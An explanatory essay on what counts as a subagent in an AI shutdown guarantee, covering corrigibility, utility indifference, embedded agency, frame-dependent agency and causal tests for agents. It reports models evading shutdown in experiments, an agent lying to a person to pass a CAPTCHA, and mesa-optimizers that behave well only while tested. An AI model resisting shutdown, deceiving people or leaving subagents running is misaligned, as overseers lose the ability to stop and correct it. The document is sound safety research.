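# What counts as a subagent in an AI shutdown guarantee

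## What a shutdown guarantee promises and what it must name

A shutdown guarantee is a claim that a named artificial intelligence (AI) system will stop operating when an authorised person gives the command. The idea comes from ordinary machinery, such as an escalator with a red stop button, but it is harder to apply to AI agents, which are systems that select actions to serve some goal. An agent can write programs, start other AI systems, schedule tasks for next week and pay people to run errands, and any of these may carry on after the agent itself has halted. An agent that another agent has created, started or engaged to act for it is usually called a "subagent". Whoever offers a shutdown guarantee has to decide which of the things an agent leaves behind count as subagents, and there is no settled test for this.

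*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives an early example, in which an agent at the start of a construction project will write new software to run all the heavy machinery. The agent can write the software so that the machines halt safely when somebody presses the agent's shutdown button, or it can leave that feature out. If it leaves the feature out, pressing the button stops the agent, but the machines keep working under the instructions it wrote.

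Nearly everyone would want the machinery to stop too, but the reason is hard to turn into a rule. If it must stop because the agent wrote its software, then so must a spreadsheet formula that the agent wrote for the site accountant. If it must stop because heavy machinery is dangerous, then it is unclear why it matters who wrote the software, or whether the guarantee needs the word "subagent".

### The shutdown problem

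Soares and his co-authors studied what they called corrigible agents, which accept correction and shutdown and do not obstruct them. The shutdown problem is a small version of the problem of designing such agents. The task is to design a capable agent that stops when someone presses a button, does not interfere with the button, and otherwise does its job well.

Their agent is an expected utility maximiser, which means that it assigns a number (a utility) to every outcome and picks the action with the highest average. The model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent, having observed which, acts again. The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal work, which is a first and possibly flawed attempt to write down their goals, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a single function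 U that meets five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to bring the press about in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to "construct" subagents and successors only on condition that these, too, "obey shutdown commands".
5. In all other respects the agent maximises U_N.

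A successor is an agent that replaces the one that made it, including a modified version of the same agent. Without the fourth desideratum, an agent could satisfy the first three and still build a second agent that has no shutdown button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that a corrigible agent is of little use if it replaces itself with a more capable one that is not corrigible.

The building site enters as an illustration of how hard the fourth desideratum is to meet. The main candidate for U that Soares and colleagues examined uses a technique called utility indifference. If nobody presses the button, U equals U_N. If somebody does, U equals U_S plus a correction f, which depends on the agent's first action a:

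f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here E stands for the expected value. The correction makes the agent expect the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, which is meant to remove any reason to fight over it. Adding f(a) to the expected value of U_S after a press cancels the U_S terms and leaves E[U_N | no press, a], the same value the agent expects without a press. So when the agent compares software that obeys the shutdown command with software that does not, only the difference in normal usefulness counts. If leaving the feature out saves a second of computing time, the agent leaves it out, however severely the programmers wrote U_S to penalize machinery that keeps running. Armstrong, one of the four authors, had a version of the technique that avoids this failure, but it produces an agent that acts as if it had false beliefs.

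Even an agent with the right incentives, one that would make reasonable sacrifices to keep its subagents stoppable, would need to know which of its products are subagents. The 2015 paper doesn't define the term, and its wording varies. In the introduction, the authors require that programmers keep the ability to shut the system down as it "creates new subsystems", but in the next sentence they restate this as a condition on creating "new agents". "Subsystem" is a much broader term than "agent", since it includes things like a logging routine. The later building-site example concerns software for machinery, and in commenting on the result, the authors extend it to an agent that acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own code.

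The words "construct" and "commands" in the fourth desideratum are also loose. An agent that sends instructions to an existing AI model, or hires a person, has not constructed anything in the usual sense. "Commands" leaves unclear which button must stop a subagent. One of the dangers the paper lists is an agent that builds new agents "without shutdown buttons of their own", which suggests one button per agent. But the machines on the building site are supposed to halt when somebody presses the original agent's button. If each agent has its own button, stopping the original leaves the others running until someone finds and presses theirs.

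Later work has mostly kept the word. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates the requirement almost unchanged, for any sub-agents or successors that the agent constructs. *Corrigibility Transformation* uses the term "secondary agents" for all of an agent's descendants, whether they work for it or replace it, and gives a method for making them all corrigible. The method assumes that the set of actions that create incorrigible agents is known. The paper says that a full account of which actions create new agents is beyond its scope, and suggests using the actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal as a short-term approximation. That would miss the building site example, where the agent writes software and trains nothing. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) defines sub-agents broadly, modeling them as new physical processes that the agent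 could start.

Philosophers working on the shutdown problem have tended to set aside the requirement that an agent preserve shutdown in the subagents it creates. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, keeps three conditions: the agent shuts down when the button is pressed, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He notes that corrigibility, as earlier defined, requires more, including that the agent keep accepting correction as it creates subagents. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, uses three similar conditions, tied to stated circumstances, and also leaves out the requirement about subagents. This is a fair way to isolate the question of what a single agent would do about its button, but an agent could meet all three of Thornley's conditions while subagents it had created kept running. Thornley does count an agent's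 copying itself to new servers as a way of resisting shutdown, so the ban on preventing it covers some subagents. But an agent that made copies only to work faster would not obviously have broken that ban.

### The form of a guarantee

Every shutdown guarantee promises that when a specified principal gives a specified command, everything in a specified scope stops. The principal is the person or body that the agent acts for and that may give the command. The scope is the set of processes, systems or people that will stop.

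"Stops" also needs a careful definition. Soares and colleagues asked what an agent should do if it receives the shutdown signal while constructing a building. Letting go of its machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but first taking down everything it has begun would keep parts of it active for hours or days. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies have regulated the halting of machines, finds the same difficulty in chemical plants, where cutting the power abruptly can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that a shutdown cannot necessarily reverse what an agent has already done, such as changing another organisation's system or sending information outside. So a guarantee covers only further action, and it must let the agent stop in an orderly way.

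Existing law does little to define the scope of a shutdown. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and Perez observes that such provisions don't specify where in the system the halt should apply. Of the forty AI-governance instruments he surveyed, seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those (from the EU, Korea and Vietnam) are aimed at a system in operation.

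The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026, does try to define what must be shut down. Large providers would have to keep the technical ability to stop a "covered technology" from running, cut off its users and shut it down. A covered technology is an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. The definitions mention neither copies nor subagents. The closest they come is a list of loss-of-control scenarios, which includes a system gaining unauthorised access to its own model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need in order to copy it. Readers would have to infer from the $100 million threshold whether the bill covers a program that a covered system wrote.

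### Two ways to get the scope wrong

If a guarantee's scope is too narrow, work can continue after the agent has halted. Engineers already see this in ordinary systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supervising agent that hands tasks to sub-agents, which keep running with nobody watching them when someone terminates the supervisor. Lu adds scheduled jobs, saved instructions that other programs later pick up, and, worse, a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so that stopping the agent triggers the task.

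*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. A controller then cancels the task, revokes the agent's credential (the digital key that lets it use the service) and confirms that its process has exited. All three steps succeed, but the queue has already accepted the message, and a remote worker can still turn the reservation into a real transaction. In the paper's tests, runs that relied on cancellation alone let through an action of this kind, and so did a run that only retired the agent's authority at its source. Runs in which the receiving service also refused anything under the retired authority blocked the action. Zhu and Wang did only a handful of runs, in a test suite they built themselves, so the results show that this failure can happen but not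 how often it does.

None of these examples requires an agent that resists being stopped, which matters because the evidence for resistance is in dispute. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When they were instructed to comply, the rate fell to 0 and 2 per cent for two of them and to 72 per cent for the third, Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions told them how to shut down. Thorstad concludes that results like these are weak grounds for expecting resistance where a catastrophe is at stake. He may well be right, but the machines on the building site would still be running,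 because the agent that left them running was not trying to interfere with the shutdown button.

A scope can also be too wide. If every process an agent starts is a subagent, the agent may not send an email unless the mail servers that carry it will halt on command, and it may not ask a database to run a query. Such an agent is close to useless, and a developer who wanted a useful one would ignore the rule. Wide scopes also cover other people's work. The remote worker in Zhu and Wang's example serves a second, unrelated client with valid authority of its own. Deleting the worker would stop the second client's work along with the first agent's remaining work. Lu expects the same problem whenever records of who started what are incomplete, because an operator who cannot identify the affected tasks will interrupt others too.

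This has happened across a whole company. Perez writes that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an AI developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

Other promises are too wide because nobody could keep them. If an agent hires a person, the principal can cancel the contract and ask the person to stop, but the person may not comply. A guarantee that covers such people is false as soon as one of them carries on. Even with software, an agent can put too much effort into ensuring shutdown. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to pass on its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might spend valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could be shut down.

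### Five cases

Five cases make it possible to compare definitions. In each, someone gives the agent the stop command while it is managing the building project.

- A copy of the agent. To handle purchasing, the agent has copied its own weights to a rented server and started them there. Two instances (running processes of the same model) now exist, with the same abilities and the same goal. The command goes to the original.
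- An autonomous script. The agent has written a short program that checks the stock of cement every night and orders more when it falls below a fixed level. The program contains no AI and never changes its rule. It has access to the project's bank account.
- Another model that the agent prompts. The agent has written to a language model run by a different company, given it an email account, and asked it to negotiate with suppliers over the coming week. The agent did not build this model and cannot alter it.
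- A hired human. Through an online marketplace the agent has engaged and paid a surveyor to inspect a neighbouring plot. The surveyor does not know that the client is an AI system.
- An internal search process. To plan the order of work, the agent runs a procedure that proposes thousands of schedules, scores them, keeps the best and varies them again. It all takes place inside the agent's own process, and it pursues a high score with some persistence.

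These are all plausible. Thornley cites a 2023 test in which an AI agent got a person to help it solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and lied to them about having a visual impairment.

The five cases separate features that occur together in the building-site example. The agent made both the copy and the script, but only the copy is much like an agent. The other company's model and the surveyor existed beforehand and have, or may have, other clients. The search is the only one of the five that an agent can hardly do without, since almost any kind of planning involves some search, though it might seem to need no separate command because it never leaves the agent.

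### What a good definition has to do

In a shutdown guarantee, the definition of "subagent" has to cover anything the agent set going that could, after the shutdown command, do the sort of harm the command was supposed to prevent. A definition that covered full copies of the agent but missed the software for the heavy machinery would be inadequate.

A shutdown guarantee also must not interfere with ordinary work. Soares and colleagues saw a tension between their fourth desideratum and their fifth, which asks the agent to do its normal job. They did not know how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour. The more things count as subagents, the more time and effort this takes.

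The fourth desideratum governs what an agent constructs, so the agent or an overseer must be able to apply the definition before construction starts. Engineering checks usually come afterwards. Lu proposes an independent verifier that looks for running processes, pending tasks and leftover access once a shutdown is under way. Zhu and Wang's protocol returns "indeterminate" when the evidence is incomplete, which is more accurate than counting a timeout as success. These checks are useful, but they detect a violation only after it has happened. If a definition depends on facts that nobody can know until the new system has run for a while, an agent cannot follow it and an overseer cannot enforce it in time.

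The definition must also apply to whatever the subagent creates. If the copy on the rented server writes a script of its own, or the other company's model hands half its negotiations to a third model, the guarantee must cover the script and the third model too. *Corrigibility Transformation* asks each secondary agent to pass the property on to the next. A definition that refers only to what the original agent did directly covers the first subagents but not the ones they create or delegate to.

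Last, the definition should hold up when an agent is looking for gaps in it. Soares and colleagues objected to penalising an agent for deception because an agent that still has a reason to deceive will search for methods that the definition of "deception" misses. Similarly, an agent with a reason to keep its work going could build something that does everything a subagent does but falls just outside the definition of "subagent".

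## Why an agent inside the world has no given boundary

The standard theory of rational action starts with an agent that is already separate from its environment. At each step the agent sends the environment an action and receives an observation and often a reward, and nothing else passes between them. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, uses the same model. A shutdown guarantee for such an agent would clearly cover everything on the agent's side of the line between the two, called the agent boundary. An agent that runs on ordinary computers, where it can start programs and copy itself, has no such boundary given in advance.

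### Agents outside and inside their world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so it could not exist inside any of the environments it reasons about.

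Emmy, by contrast, is an embedded agent. She is made of the same stuff as her environment, and events in it can change or copy her. She is smaller than the world she reasons about, she can improve herself, and she has no well-defined input and output channels. Suppose the world contains a second Emmy who runs the same code and has had the same experiences. Demski and Garrabrant write that whether she controls one robot or two depends on how she draws the boundary around "yourself". The agent that copied its weights to a rented server is in the same position.

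Physics doesn't supply the boundary either, because its laws are the same where there is a human and where there is none. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) starts from this observation and looks for agents in simple artificial universes with uniform laws. One is the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which small patterns called gliders move. Many existing methods pick out the important structures at one moment and then match them with the structures at the next. When two gliders collide, these methods often don't determine which glider, if either, has survived. Biehl proposed treating a pattern in space and time as one entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. This gives a principled boundary, but soap bubbles have one too. His definition also leaves out the pursuit of goals.

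A modeller can still describe an embedded agent using the standard split between agent and environment. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) does this by marking off some of the environment's own state as the agent's inputs, outputs and internal memory. The rest then behaves as a standard environment, but the modeller has to choose which part to mark off.

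### Making a successor you can trust

Demski and Garrabrant use the term "robust delegation" for the problem an agent faces when it makes a successor more capable than itself. The first agent decides exactly what the successor will be like. But once the successor is running, it is the more intelligent of the two, and the first agent needs it not to use that intelligence against the first agent's goals.

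An agent that delegates to a successor faces two basic difficulties. First, it may not understand its own goals well enough to write them down. Second, delegation saves work only if the successor can act in situations the first agent did not foresee, so the first agent has to trust the successor without being able to predict its moves. People do this when they plan a route through a strange city and leave the individual steps to their later selves.

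It is hard to state when such trust is justified. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that an agent can't consistently trust its successor on the grounds that it trusts the results of its own reasoning. If the agent instead trusts its successor for no reason, it can put a task off forever, since its future self can always do it later.

Goodhart's law also applies. If the successor pursues a measure that only roughly matches what the first agent wants, the mismatch matters more the harder the successor optimises. One remedy is a "quantilizer", which optimises less hard by picking at random from the best fraction f of a set of actions that are safe on average. If the average error over the whole set is at most c, the quantilizer overestimates the value of its choice by at most c/f on average. But a quantilizer has no particular reason to build another quantilizer. Corrigibility, which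 Demski and Garrabrant list among the problems of robust delegation, can be lost in the same way.

### Parts with goals of their own

"Subsystem alignment" is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. Thinking has to be built from simpler computations, and some of these may pursue goals. Demski and Garrabrant give three ways this can happen.

When an agent divides its work, it can end up with parts whose goals conflict with its own. An agent that builds houses might start a subagent to handle the stairs, and a subagent that cared only about stairs would make bad houses. Conflict can also come from how the agent checks its parts. If it rewards a part for appearing to do its job, the part has a reason to work on appearances. The agent could avoid this by giving the part its whole goal, but it would then contain a second house-building agent, which defeats the purpose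 of giving each part a smaller goal.

The last is search. An agent that doesn't know how to solve a problem may try many candidate solutions and keep whichever scores best. If the candidates are complex enough, the winner may itself be a procedure that searches for solutions, with an aim that matches the agent's during testing but differs afterwards. Demski and Garrabrant call such a procedure a "mesa-optimizer". It could deliberately behave well until testing was over. Whether today's networks contain such procedures is an empirical question, but testing has severe theoretical limits. For example, if a program has printed only ones so far, the time an observer must wait to be sure it will never print a zero grows, in the worst case, faster than any computable function of the program's length.

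### One act under two boundaries

Whether a procedure is an outside helper or part of the agent depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. Suppose the agent on the building project runs its internal search for schedules on a rented server instead of in its own process. The code, inputs and resulting schedule are the same, and in both cases the agent has loaded a program into memory and had a processor run it. If we draw the boundary around the agent's original process, the search on the server is a helper and the agent has a problem of robust delegation, but if we draw it around every machine the agent is using, the search is part of the agent and the problem is subsystem alignment.

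Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about time. To an embedded agent, its future self is just another part of the environment, so there is "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals the same.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this redescription. It starts with an environment in which k agents interact. If a modeller fixes the policies of some of them (the rules by which they choose their actions), the result is an environment with fewer agents. The fixed agents now count as part of the environment, although they behave as they did before.

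This is less damaging to a shutdown guarantee than it looks, provided the boundary stays fixed. If the search on the server is part of the agent, stopping the agent means stopping the search, and if it is a subagent, the clause about subagents covers it. The loophole appears when the boundary moves between clauses, so that the search counts as part of the agent when determining what the agent has constructed, but as part of the environment when someone presses the shutdown button.

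### What changes when the boundary moves

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows how moving the boundary affects the theory of reinforcement learning. Jiang's example is a program that learns to play a video game from the screen. Programmers commonly shrink the image before passing it to a neural network, and they can count the shrinking as part of the environment or part of the agent. The program runs identically either way, but the choice changes the states. It therefore generally changes Q*, the function that gives the best total reward obtainable from each state and action.

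A small example of Jiang's shows how much can depend on this. Two situations are equally likely, and there is only one possible action, which earns a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The learner cannot tell the situations apart and predicts 0.5 for both. A standard type of theorem guarantees that the learner's average reward v satisfies

v ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

where v* is the best achievable average. C measures how well the training data cover the possible actions, and here it is 1. The term ε is the error from imperfect learning, here 0, and ε_approx is the average squared gap between the true rewards and the closest prediction available to the learner.

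If the step that loses the distinction belongs to the agent, the environment has two situations and the prediction is off by 0.5 in each. ε_approx is 0.25, and the theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. Rewards are never negative, so this guarantee is useless. If the step belongs to the environment, there is one situation with a coin-flip reward, the prediction is exactly right, and the theorem guarantees 0.5. The learner earns 0.5 on average under both descriptions.

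Random numbers give a more extreme case. A computer game produces its apparent chance events with a pseudorandom generator, a procedure whose internal state determines every number it will produce. If a modeller includes that state in what the agent sees, nothing in the game is random any more, and the optimal policy is to play as someone who knows every dice roll in advance would. Jiang shows that an ordinary learner can learn nothing from watching such a player. If the player can always choose the winning move at the end, it has no reason to improve its odds earlier, so its earlier moves can be arbitrary.

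Optimal policies and the usual measures of a learner's error therefore depend on the boundary. The average reward of a fixed policy from the start of the game does not, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy and adding up the rewards. Similarly, the boundary affects whether the agent counts as having "stopped" after a shutdown command, but not whether the machines on the building site keep moving.

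### The argument that agency depends on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further than Jiang and argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on a set of prior choices, which they call a reference frame. They split a definition of agency from Barandiaran and colleagues into four conditions and argue that each requires a choice that the system itself does not determine.

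**Individuality** requires an agent to be distinct from its surroundings. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or as an object in the hand, depending on the activity. Abel and colleagues, citing Jiang, give the example of a learning program built on a neural network. Its boundary could include the pseudorandom generator and every layer of the network, or only the last few layers. They concede that this condition may seem different from the others, since it concerns which system is under discussion, but they rest their argument on all four.

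**Source of action.** An agent must originate what it does, as a bird does when it flaps its wings and a wall does not when a wrecking ball knocks it down. Abel and colleagues argue that whether something meets this condition depends on which causes the model includes. They point out that a causal test for agents that Kenton and colleagues proposed in 2023 is explicitly relative to a choice of variables. The cement script sends its own orders, but if the model includes the planning agent that wrote the script, that agent could count as their source.

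**Goal-directedness.** Any system's outputs fit some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be described as having that goal, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Similarly, in mathematical work on inferring goals from behaviour, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does. To separate real goals from empty ones, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

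**Adaptivity.** An agent must adjust its behaviour to its inputs, and someone has to decide which adjustments count. The cement script orders more when stocks are low, so it adapts if any change in output counts, but not if adapting means changing its ordering rule.

Since agency requires all four, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is relative to a frame. They call their argument "purely philosophical" and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to later work. They establish that calling something an agent requires further choices, which they repeatedly call arbitrary, but they don't show that every choice is as good as every other. They leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and mention predictive power as a candidate.

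### From "relative" to "unprincipled"

Formal work since then suggests that the facts rule out many frames. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) examines when several agents may be treated as one. In a common design for learning programs, an "actor" picks actions that a "critic" rates highly, and the critic learns to predict the reward. Neither aims at the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple version of this design, modelling the pair as one agent that maximises the reward correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the parts.

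They also prove that, under their conditions for a faithful description, grouping the parts of a system together can produce an agent only in a trivial sense if the parts follow fixed rules that don't respond to changes in the rules around them and the simpler description loses no information about the inputs. In a simulation of five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels, treating each country as one agent cut prediction error by 95.0 and 88.6 per cent under two voting systems, compared with assuming that nothing changed. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, treating countries as agents did 9.3 per cent worse than that assumption. The simulation is a proof of concept with deliberately simple assumptions, but it shows that a frame can fail a test.

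Other writers reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's choices. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that accounts based on outside interpretation may give different answers depending on how much agency the observer assumes. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that organisms produce and maintain the constraints that keep them going, so their norms come from within, whereas a thermostat gets its purpose from a user or designer. If they are right, a living cell has a boundary that nobody needs to choose. That would not help much in finding the boundary of a planning program, which doesn't rebuild the server it runs on and has no obvious membrane.

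A shutdown guarantee probably needs someone to choose a frame, but there may still be a principled way to choose one. The choice between metres and yards is a convention, yet once a builder has specified a six-metre beam, whether the delivered beam is long enough is a matter of fact. A guarantee can likewise state its frame by listing what counts as inside and how long after the command everything must have stopped. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) treats agency in roughly this way. Its definition requires the researcher to declare what counts as outside, which things count as objects and over what period to measure, and it compares systems only when these choices match. The dependence on those choices is then, in the paper's words, "not an arbitrary observer effect".

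Unlike a length in yards, which converts exactly into metres, a promise about one process can't be converted into a promise about everything that process has started. The choice of frame therefore needs a defence. Like a definition of "subagent", a frame should cover whatever could still do the harm that the command was meant to prevent. Predicting the agent's decisions well is not enough, because a frame may do that while leaving out a nightly script that could still do the harm.

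Jiang responded to this problem by restating the assumptions of his theorems so that they hold or fail regardless of where the boundary lies. Similarly, a shutdown guarantee could list particular processes, accounts and pending tasks and guarantee that each will stop, whether or not it is an agent. This works for whatever exists when someone writes the list. If the agent can create new things, the guarantee also needs a rule that covers them, and that rule has to define what makes a new thing the agent's.

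### Three boundaries around one planner

Suppose the agent on the building project appears at first to consist of a planner, a running process that decides what the site needs next. The planner keeps a file of instructions that lists the outstanding orders and the steps for the coming week. Every night at two o'clock, the operating system starts a scheduled job that reads the file and has a new instance of the model carry out the instructions. A remote worker on another company's server has agreed to book deliveries for the planner all week, and it does similar work for other clients. The principal gives the stop command at noon.

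| Boundary | What the operator halts | What still runs |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's process | The planner | The scheduled job, which starts a new instance at two o'clock, and the remote worker |
| Everything in the planner's own account | The planner and the scheduled job; the operator also locks the file | The remote worker, using the instructions it already has |
| Everything acting on the planner's instructions | All of the above, and the worker's task for the planner | The worker's process, for its other clients only |

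Under the narrowest boundary, the guarantee is true at noon, but by five past two a new instance with the same weights is following the same plan. The file makes this possible, although a file does not run and so cannot be halted. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) give a formal account of how an agent's surroundings can serve as memory. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees an earlier one, as a folded page corner shows where a reader stopped. They prove that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one entry without losing any information about the next observation. In one of their experiments, simple learning programs had to find a goal on a grid. Programs with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path marked out collected more reward than programs with 64 that could not. Nobody had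 designed the programs to use the path as memory. An agent may therefore depend on things outside its process that no developer considered part of it.

Descriptions of current AI agents don't settle whether the file is part of the agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, counts prompts, memory, tools and scheduling as parts of the agent, which comes close to the middle boundary. It leaves out the temporary state of the running process because that state usually disappears when the task ends. This is reasonable in a study of how agents improve, but when an operator kills the planner, the temporary state disappears and everything the survey counts as the agent survives. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) treats a change to a shared memory buffer as an action on the external environment, so if several agents used the planner's file, the file would be outside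 the agent.

The widest boundary includes one of the remote worker's tasks but not the rest of the worker. Halting the whole worker would interrupt its work for other clients, as in Zhu and Wang's example, so the operator has to cancel only that task, and the other company has to cooperate. Whether this is worth doing depends on why the principal gave the command. If the planner's model had been behaving strangely and the worker only books deliveries from a fixed list, the middle boundary may be enough. But if the planner had been ordering the wrong materials, the worker will keep booking their delivery until someone cancels its task.

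## First view: a subagent is a system that adapts to serve a goal

Suppose the principal stops the agent on the building project and then freezes the project's bank account. The cement script tries to place its order every night, and the payment fails each time. The copy on the rented server can't use the account either, but it can ask the supplier for credit, look for another supplier or try a different account. The operator has to block the script only once, whereas the copy can look for a way around each new block. On this view, a leftover process is dangerous because it responds to obstacles, so "subagent" should mean a system that adapts what it does to serve a goal.

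This definition would keep the scope of a guarantee fairly narrow. A database that runs the agent's query doesn't look for another way to get the answer when the query fails, so it isn't a subagent and the agent can keep using it. The definition also applies to whatever a subagent creates, because it depends on how a system behaves, not who built it. But it is incomplete, because the site's crane driver also adapts to serve goals. A subagent must also be something the agent created, started or engaged. It is harder to say what counts as adapting to serve a goal, and whether anyone can test for it.

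### Armstrong's robot and the hundred doors

In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, asks whether a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate is a subagent. The best definition of subagents he had found was "reactive intelligences with planning abilities". For example, a meteor heading for Earth would normally have a large effect on the future, but a capable subagent would divert it. An observer could therefore, in principle, detect a subagent from how little such accidents change the outcome.

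In a smaller example of Armstrong's, an AI called Clippy wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors. Opening any door seals the rest for ever. Clippy is about to go to sleep, but it can first program a simple robot to open a door. The robot has a sound recorder, and a few seconds after Clippy falls asleep, somebody will announce where the paperclip is. A robot that ignores the announcement and picks a door at random gets the paperclip 1 per cent of the time, while one that uses the announcement always gets it. Clippy can't have put the answer into the program, because nobody had announced it yet, so the difference comes entirely from how the robot uses information that arrives after Clippy has fallen asleep.

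Armstrong then adds a human guard who tries to keep the robot away from the doors. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, one with a cannon has to aim, and one with neither has to bargain with or trick the guard. Bargaining takes far more information processing than setting off a bomb, and Armstrong hoped to turn such differences into a scale. A robot that only carries out actions prepared in advance would be at the bottom, and a robot that Clippy had moved into and controlled directly would be at the top. He thought the idea would probably fail without something more. One difficulty is that the robot with the bomb is near the bottom of the scale but still kills the guard.

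### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formally defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is very good at reducing the flow of water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares that chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. Going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3, so the mouse should go right.

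Kenton and colleagues then give each of the three ordinary variables a "mechanism variable", which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on the others. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism of U is the rule for placing the cheese, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter can test whether the mouse adapts by changing a mechanism, which alters the odds in every trial and gives the mouse a chance to learn about the change. If the cheese is on the right only 10 per cent of the time, going right succeeds with probability 0.3, and a mouse that adapts will start going left. Moving the cheese in a single trial, after the mouse has settled on a rule, would not show whether it adapts.

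The identification procedure has three steps:

1. The experimenter holds every variable fixed except two, changes one of those and checks whether the other responds. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow between them. Repeating this for every pair gives a causal graph that includes the mechanisms.
2. Some arrows between mechanisms are "terminal", which roughly means that the agent cares about the variable for its own sake. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if V's mechanism still responds after the experimenter has cut W off from everything it affects, and stops responding once the experimenter has cut V off from everything that V affects.
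3. A variable whose mechanism has a terminal arrow coming in is a decision, and one whose mechanism has a terminal arrow going out is a utility. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

For the mouse, the arrow from the cheese rule to the decision rule is terminal. The arrow from the ice to the decision rule is not terminal, because the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. So D is a decision, U is what the decision serves, and the mouse's position is only a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change, which is a demanding requirement for a real system.

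The third step groups variables by goal, so it merges agents that have the same goal. When Kenton and colleagues apply the procedure to a person and a robot that serve the same utility, it returns a single agent, which they consider a mistake and hope to correct. The procedure would presumably also merge the planner with its copy on the rented server. This mistake is fairly harmless for a shutdown guarantee, as long as the operator stops every part of the merged agent.

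### The script or the planner that wrote it

Suppose the cement supplier changes its website so that the button that used to place orders now cancels them. The script keeps pressing the button, so it isn't an agent by the causal test. But the planner would have written the script differently if it had known about the change.

Kenton and colleagues discuss the same situation with a thermostat. If the heater started cooling the room instead of warming it, an existing thermostat would not adapt, but designers who knew about the change would probably have built it differently. They conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. They conclude the same about most reinforcement learning programs. The training process adapts, but the policy it produces is frozen, so the policy alone is generally not an agent.

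The test therefore treats the planner and script together as an agent. But a guarantee that covers only adaptive systems still doesn't cover the script, because once the principal gives the stop command, the planner halts and leaves only the script, which can't adapt without the planner.

An operator could get the opposite answer by leaving the planner out of the model. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer and the correctness of its readings. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision. If it leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led someone to make a different thermometer. Similarly, an operator who models only the script and the cement might conclude that the script is an agent. Abel and colleagues describe this dependence on a frame. A guarantee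 could deal with it by limiting the test to what can still adapt after the planner has stopped.

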